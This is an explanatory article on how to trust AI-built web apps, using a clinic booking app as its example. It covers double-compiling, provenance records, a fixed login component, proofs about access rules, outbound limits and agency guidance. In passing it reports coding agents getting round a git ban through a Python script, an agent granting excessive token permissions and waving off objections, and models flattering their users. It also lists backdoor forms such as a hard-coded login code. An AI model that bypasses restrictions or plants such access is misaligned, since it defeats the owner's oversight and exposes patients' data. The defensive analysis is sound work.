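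Thompson's attack depends on everyone using the same compiler. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) describes how a second compiler can expose the attack, an idea he credits to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, T a compiler with a different origin, and c(s, T) the result of compiling s with T.

1. Compile s with A. The result should be A again, which confirms that the process is repeatable.
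2. Compile s with T, giving X = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with X, giving Y = c(s, X).
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will be a different file from A, because T translates code in its own way. But if s is A's source, X should behave exactly as A does, so it should translate s into A. The suspect compiler doesn't run in steps 2 and 3, so it can't put anything into Y. If Y and A match, A contains nothing that isn't in s. If they differ, either A contains something hidden or one of the test's assumptions is false.

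T can contain hidden code, as long as that code wouldn't affect this test in the same way as the hidden code in A, so an attacker would have to subvert two unrelated compilers. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the much larger GCC as T. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), also applies it to GCC.

The test shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so a generated app with a backdoor written openly in its source would pass.

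### Why the test doesn't work on a language model

Double-compiling requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. A language model normally doesn't, because it picks each token partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it choose the most probable token every time, but its answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reported that sending one prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

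The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes at once can change the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change which word the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

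If a model's output were repeatable, an outsider could confirm which model and instructions a platform company had used, provided the company disclosed them and recorded every web page and error message the agent had read. This wouldn't show that the model had no backdoor, because a model with a backdoor would also produce the same output each time. Model weights also have no readable source to be checked against. And a request in English is less precise than a C program, which behaves the same way when built with any two compilers that have no backdoors. It leaves so much open that three app builders turned one prompt into nine distinct projects.

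Monperrus suggests a looser comparison, in which two models build programs from the same written specification and someone checks whether the programs behave alike. This would expose many misunderstandings but, like other outside tests, would probably miss the clinic's fixed login code.

He also argues that people should review the specification rather than the code. In his experiment, Claude Code wrote a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then wrote a working version of itself from the same text. Reviewing only the specification would be a mistake when checking for hidden access, because a login page with a secret password satisfies "staff can sign in" just as well as one without. Another of his suggestions is more useful here, and amounts to tracing each part of the app to a request in the specification, which requires somebody to read the code.

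A coding agent's backdoor has to be in a file, a package, a setting or the database, unlike Ken Thompson's compiler backdoor, which left no trace in any source file. Once the code is saved, it no longer depends on the model, and ordinary build tools can produce the same app from it every time.

### Provenance records and lists of components

Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what produced a piece of software, and from which inputs. For the clinic's site, a build record might link a browser bundle, identified by its hash, to the version of the repository it came from. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the build service signed it.

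SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades these records. Its first build level requires that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the commands that run during the build, so a malicious package can't forge a record.

A signed record shows that the published site came from the code the reviewer read. Such a record would have made the XZ Utils attack harder, because a rule that releases must come from the repository would have forced Jia Tan to put the altered build script where other people might have read it. The record doesn't show that the code is safe, because code with a backdoor can also be signed.

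For generated code, the most useful record would start before the build. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version, running the agent in a controlled environment and logging everything it did. If the fixed login code turned up a year later, investigators might be able to tell from the log whether it first appeared in a web page, in the platform's standing instructions or only in the model's output. That would help considerably in narrowing down the possible culprits. The platform company is one of them and would usually keep the log, so a copy held elsewhere would be better evidence.

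A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, with their versions. A JavaScript app's lockfile already contains much of this information. The list makes it quick to check whether a compromised package affects the clinic, but it misses what a dependency audit misses, and it doesn't cover the database's triggers or scheduled jobs.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

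A build is reproducible if two people who start from the same source, tools and instructions get identical files. An engineer outside the platform company could build the clinic's site from the repository and compare her bundle with the one patients receive. A match would mean the host added nothing. To make this possible, the project has to pin every package to an exact version and keep build timestamps and similar data out of the files.

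Two people who compile the same code could still get the same backdoor if they used the same subverted compiler. Bootstrappable builds address this by building the tools in stages, starting with something small enough for a person to check. In 2022 the Guix project, which makes a version of Linux, became able to build its system starting from a 357-byte binary. A clinic has no reason to do this, but a platform company whose build tools produce millions of apps might.

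The live database needs a separate comparison because the build doesn't produce its settings. An engineer can create an empty database from the files in the repository, list its rules, views, triggers and jobs, and compare that list with the live one. A trigger added directly to the live database to send new patient records to an outsider would appear only in the live list. A rule that the agent had written into the repository as `using ( true )` would appear in both lists, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

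### A login that the agent cannot edit

Some code is too risky to write from scratch for every app. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) lists data storage, finance and security among the fields where mistakes do the most harm, and argues that these need mature software. A platform could follow this advice by supplying one fixed component for sign-in and data access. The agent would design the pages and call the component, and the manager would fill in a table of who may see what.

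There would then be no place in the login check to insert the fixed code. The component would also give reviewers the reference copy that generated apps lack. If 10,000 apps use the same version, one careful audit covers all of them, and a simple comparison of fingerprints reveals any app where somebody has changed the component.

The harness has to enforce the restriction, since an instruction not to touch the component may not be enough. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by doing the same thing from a Python script. The component also has to be the only route to the data. If one of the agent's server functions holds the service key, that function can get to the data without going through the component.

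But a flaw in the shared component, like Base44's missing registration check, would affect many apps at once. An employee who could change the component could affect just as many, so the platform company should require a second person to approve every change.

### Proving that an access rule is correct

Formal verification uses logic to show that a program or rule meets a precise requirement in every case, where a test tries only some cases. Whole apps are usually too complicated for this, but access rules are short. The clinic's requirement for reading an appointment could be:

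allowed(u, a) = (u booked a) OR (u is staff)

Here u is a user and a is an appointment. A program called a solver takes the actual database rule and searches for a user and an appointment where the rule allows access but the requirement forbids it. With the correct rule, no such case exists, because the user would have to have both booked the appointment and not booked it. Once someone adds the permissive rule, the solver immediately finds a case, such as a visitor who never signed in.

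The method is even more useful on the login check. A solver works backwards from the result rather than trying codes at random, as a tester might. It finds an input that would make the function return `true` for someone who isn't staff, deriving it from the comparison in the code. If the backdoor used a digital signature instead, the solver couldn't produce a valid signature, but it could still report that a valid one would let a stranger in.

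A proof covers only what somebody has described to the solver. If the database reads "is staff" from a field that patients can edit, the rule passes the proof even though any patient can make herself staff. If another function uses the service key, the database doesn't apply the rule at all. The requirement can also be wrong, so the manager has to confirm it.

### Independent audit

An auditor can notice things that the written requirements don't mention, such as a staff account without an owner. She also has no stake in the platform company's reputation, which matters if the company or one of its employees is under suspicion. But the audit covers only one version of the app, and the agent may change the code later the same day, so the audit report should identify that version by its fingerprint.

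Reviewing a single version of the code can also miss an attack whose code has since been removed. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which somebody adds malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. The malicious code survives in the binary, but a reviewer who compares only the first and last versions of the source sees nothing wrong. Similarly, an agent session could add a function to the clinic's app that creates a staff account, run it, and then delete the function, leaving the account in place. An auditor should therefore read the history of changes as well as the current files, and check the live list of accounts.

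Most owners won't be able to afford all this. Wheeler expected few people to double-compile programs themselves. He suggested that trusted organisations do it and publish the fingerprints of what they had checked. The same arrangement would suit a platform's login component and its most common packages.

### Limits that work even if the code is bad

All of these grounds for trust can fail, so the app also needs protection that doesn't depend on good code. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took Thompson's lecture to mean that important systems should be treated as untrustworthy, with independent technical and procedural limits on what they can do.

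Least privilege means giving each part of a program only the access its job requires. The fixed login code was dangerous because the staff function queried the database with the service key. If the function had passed on the caller's own sign-in instead, the stranger could still have got past the check by sending `clinic-7788`. But the database would have treated them as a visitor who hadn't signed in and, under its row-level rules, returned an empty list.

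Agents don't reliably limit access to what a task needs. Thoughtworks' *The VibeSec reckoning* describes a video tool that a marketing employee at the consultancy built with several AI products. The AI gave an account permission to create access tokens, which would have let the account reach databases far beyond those it needed. It also recommended making the file storage public and, when the team objected, replied that every company does it. Engineers caught both problems, but a clinic's manager might well have accepted the explanation.

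Separate credentials keep the agent away from the real data. The agent works on a copy of the app filled with invented patients, and a different process publishes the approved changes using keys that the agent never receives. A later session therefore can't read patients' records, and a sentence that somebody typed into the "reason for visit" box can't reach the model unless the manager pastes it into the chat.

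Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment for programmers that runs the coding agent inside an isolated container. A vault outside the container adds the real keys to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key. A firewall blocks connections that the user hasn't allowed, and the agent's code stays in a separate repository until the user forwards it. Terok protects the programmer's computer and repository, but the published app would need its own limits.

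Keeping the keys to herself protects the owner mainly from the platform company. If the clinic keeps its database and server functions with another provider and gives the platform no production key, an employee of the platform company can look up a patient only by changing the code and getting the change published, though the other provider can still read the data.

An outbound allowlist limits which addresses the server functions can contact. For the clinic, these might be only the database and the email service. Code that tries to copy each booking to any other address would then fail. The database needs a similar limit because its triggers and scheduled jobs can send messages without the server functions. An allowlist can't stop data from leaving through a permitted service, for example in a hidden copy of each confirmation email.

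Browsers can enforce a similar list, called a content security policy. The host sends it along with the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self';
  connect-src 'self' https://clinic-project.supabase.co;
  form-action 'self'
```

The first line lets the page load scripts and other material only from the clinic's own site. The second also lets its code exchange data with the clinic's database, and the third keeps forms from submitting to other sites. Such a policy would have blocked the outside script in Pillar Security's demonstration. The exact database address matters because a policy that allowed every address ending in `supabase.co` would also allow an attacker's project there. A content security policy limits the ways code can leak data but doesn't prevent them all. For example, code can still send the patient to another page with her details in its address.

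The strongest limit is encryption that the server can't undo. The patient's browser could encrypt her reason for visiting with the clinic's public key, while the private key stays on the clinic's own computers. Somebody who downloaded the appointments table would get times and names but no readable reasons. However, the server couldn't search the reasons or put them in an email, and if the clinic lost its private key, nobody could recover them. The web page also does the encrypting, so whoever controls its code can read what she types before it's encrypted or substitute a different public key. The fixed component should therefore handle encryption as well.

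These limits would stop many of the hidden openings in the booking app:

| Form of hidden access | What would disable it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Login check with a fixed code | The function uses the caller's own database rights | Another function that holds the service key |
| Unknown administrator account | Only the owner can grant staff rights, outside the agent's reach | An account that she approves by mistake |
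| Database rule that lets everyone read | The agent can't change live rules; encryption hides the sensitive fields | Names and times, if a bad rule is published |
| Service key in the browser | The build never receives the production key | An old key that nobody has disabled |
| Function that copies form data | Outbound allowlist and content security policy | Data sent through a permitted service |
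| Malicious dependency or build step | The same two lists, and a build without production keys | Changes inside the app, with the rights of whoever is signed in |
| Undisclosed trigger, job or deploy hook | No production credentials for the agent; an outbound limit on the database | Anyone who administers the live project |

None of this works if the agent can edit the limits. An agent trying to make a blocked script load will naturally add the script's address to the policy. Only a person must be able to change the settings, and any request to change them should be put to her in words she understands, such as "this page would send patients' details to an address you haven't used before".

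### What government agencies recommend

In September 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA joined agencies from other countries in urging wider use of software bills of materials. Advice specifically about AI-built apps followed in 2026.

Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called in March for makers of AI coding tools to design and train them not to introduce vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. The NCSC's Dave Chismon published more detailed proposals at the same time, covering where a model comes from, fixed rules that limit what generated code can do, secure hosting, and lists of permitted web addresses. The hosting should protect data even if the code is poor, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*.

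In *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)*, issued on October 26, 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations that use these tools to increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises, for example from an internal prototype to a sign-in tool that handles personal information. The agency also warns that models tend to agree with their users, so an owner who asks "This is secure, isn't it?" may get the answer she hopes for. It recommends asking neutral questions and not treating a model's agreement as proof.

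The British proposals suit the clinic better because they put more of the work on companies that employ engineers. The Canadian guidance makes the user responsible for validating the results and states that secure, production-ready code still requires technical expertise. The manager doesn't have that expertise, so she would have to hire someone who does.

### A club page, a shop and a clinic

A sports club's page might hold fixtures, photos and a list of members' email addresses. Paying for an audit would make little sense, and the club can reasonably rely on the platform's own login and free scans once it has checked that non-members can't open the list. The best precaution is to collect less, for example by leaving birthdays off the form if nobody needs them.

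An online shop should send customers to a payment company's own page so that card numbers never pass through the generated code, though customers' addresses and orders remain in the app. A content security policy is especially valuable for a shop because a malicious script could imitate the payment form. The shop also needs a list of its packages, an outbound allowlist, and an outside tester before launch and after any change to accounts or checkout.

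The clinic needs nearly every safeguard: a fixed login component, rules that somebody has verified, an agent without production access, encrypted reasons for visiting, an audit tied to a specific version, and a person who will read the alerts. Many clinics would do better to keep appointments in an established booking system and let the agent build only the public pages that link to it. A backdoor in those pages couldn't reach stored records, though it could still change the link and send patients to a fake booking form. This arrangement may also be the only one that the app builder's standard terms permit.

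### The objection about speed

People choose app builders because they can have a working site the same day. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that approving each of an agent's steps would reduce it to an old-fashioned chatbot and erase the advantages of using an agent. They propose letting the agent work freely inside the container and reviewing the result in larger pieces, which saves a programmer a great deal of time. They admit that this review is still a burden and that covert changes are hard to spot. An owner who can't read code can't do the review at all.

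Making people wait also carries risks. Horne described manually written software as consistently vulnerable and called the chance to replace it a "huge opportunity". If the safe route takes a month, some clinics will keep using a spreadsheet that everyone in the office can open, and others will skip the safeguards.

Some safeguards slow things down more than others. A platform company can set up the login component, the outbound list, the content security policy and the separate credentials once for all its customers, and the owner would hardly notice them. Audits and approvals take time whenever the app changes, but fewer changes need them when those parts are fixed. If the agent can't touch sign-in, access rules or outbound connections, the manager can change the colour of a button and publish it straight away, but she would have to wait for a reviewer if she wanted to change who can see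 a patient's record.
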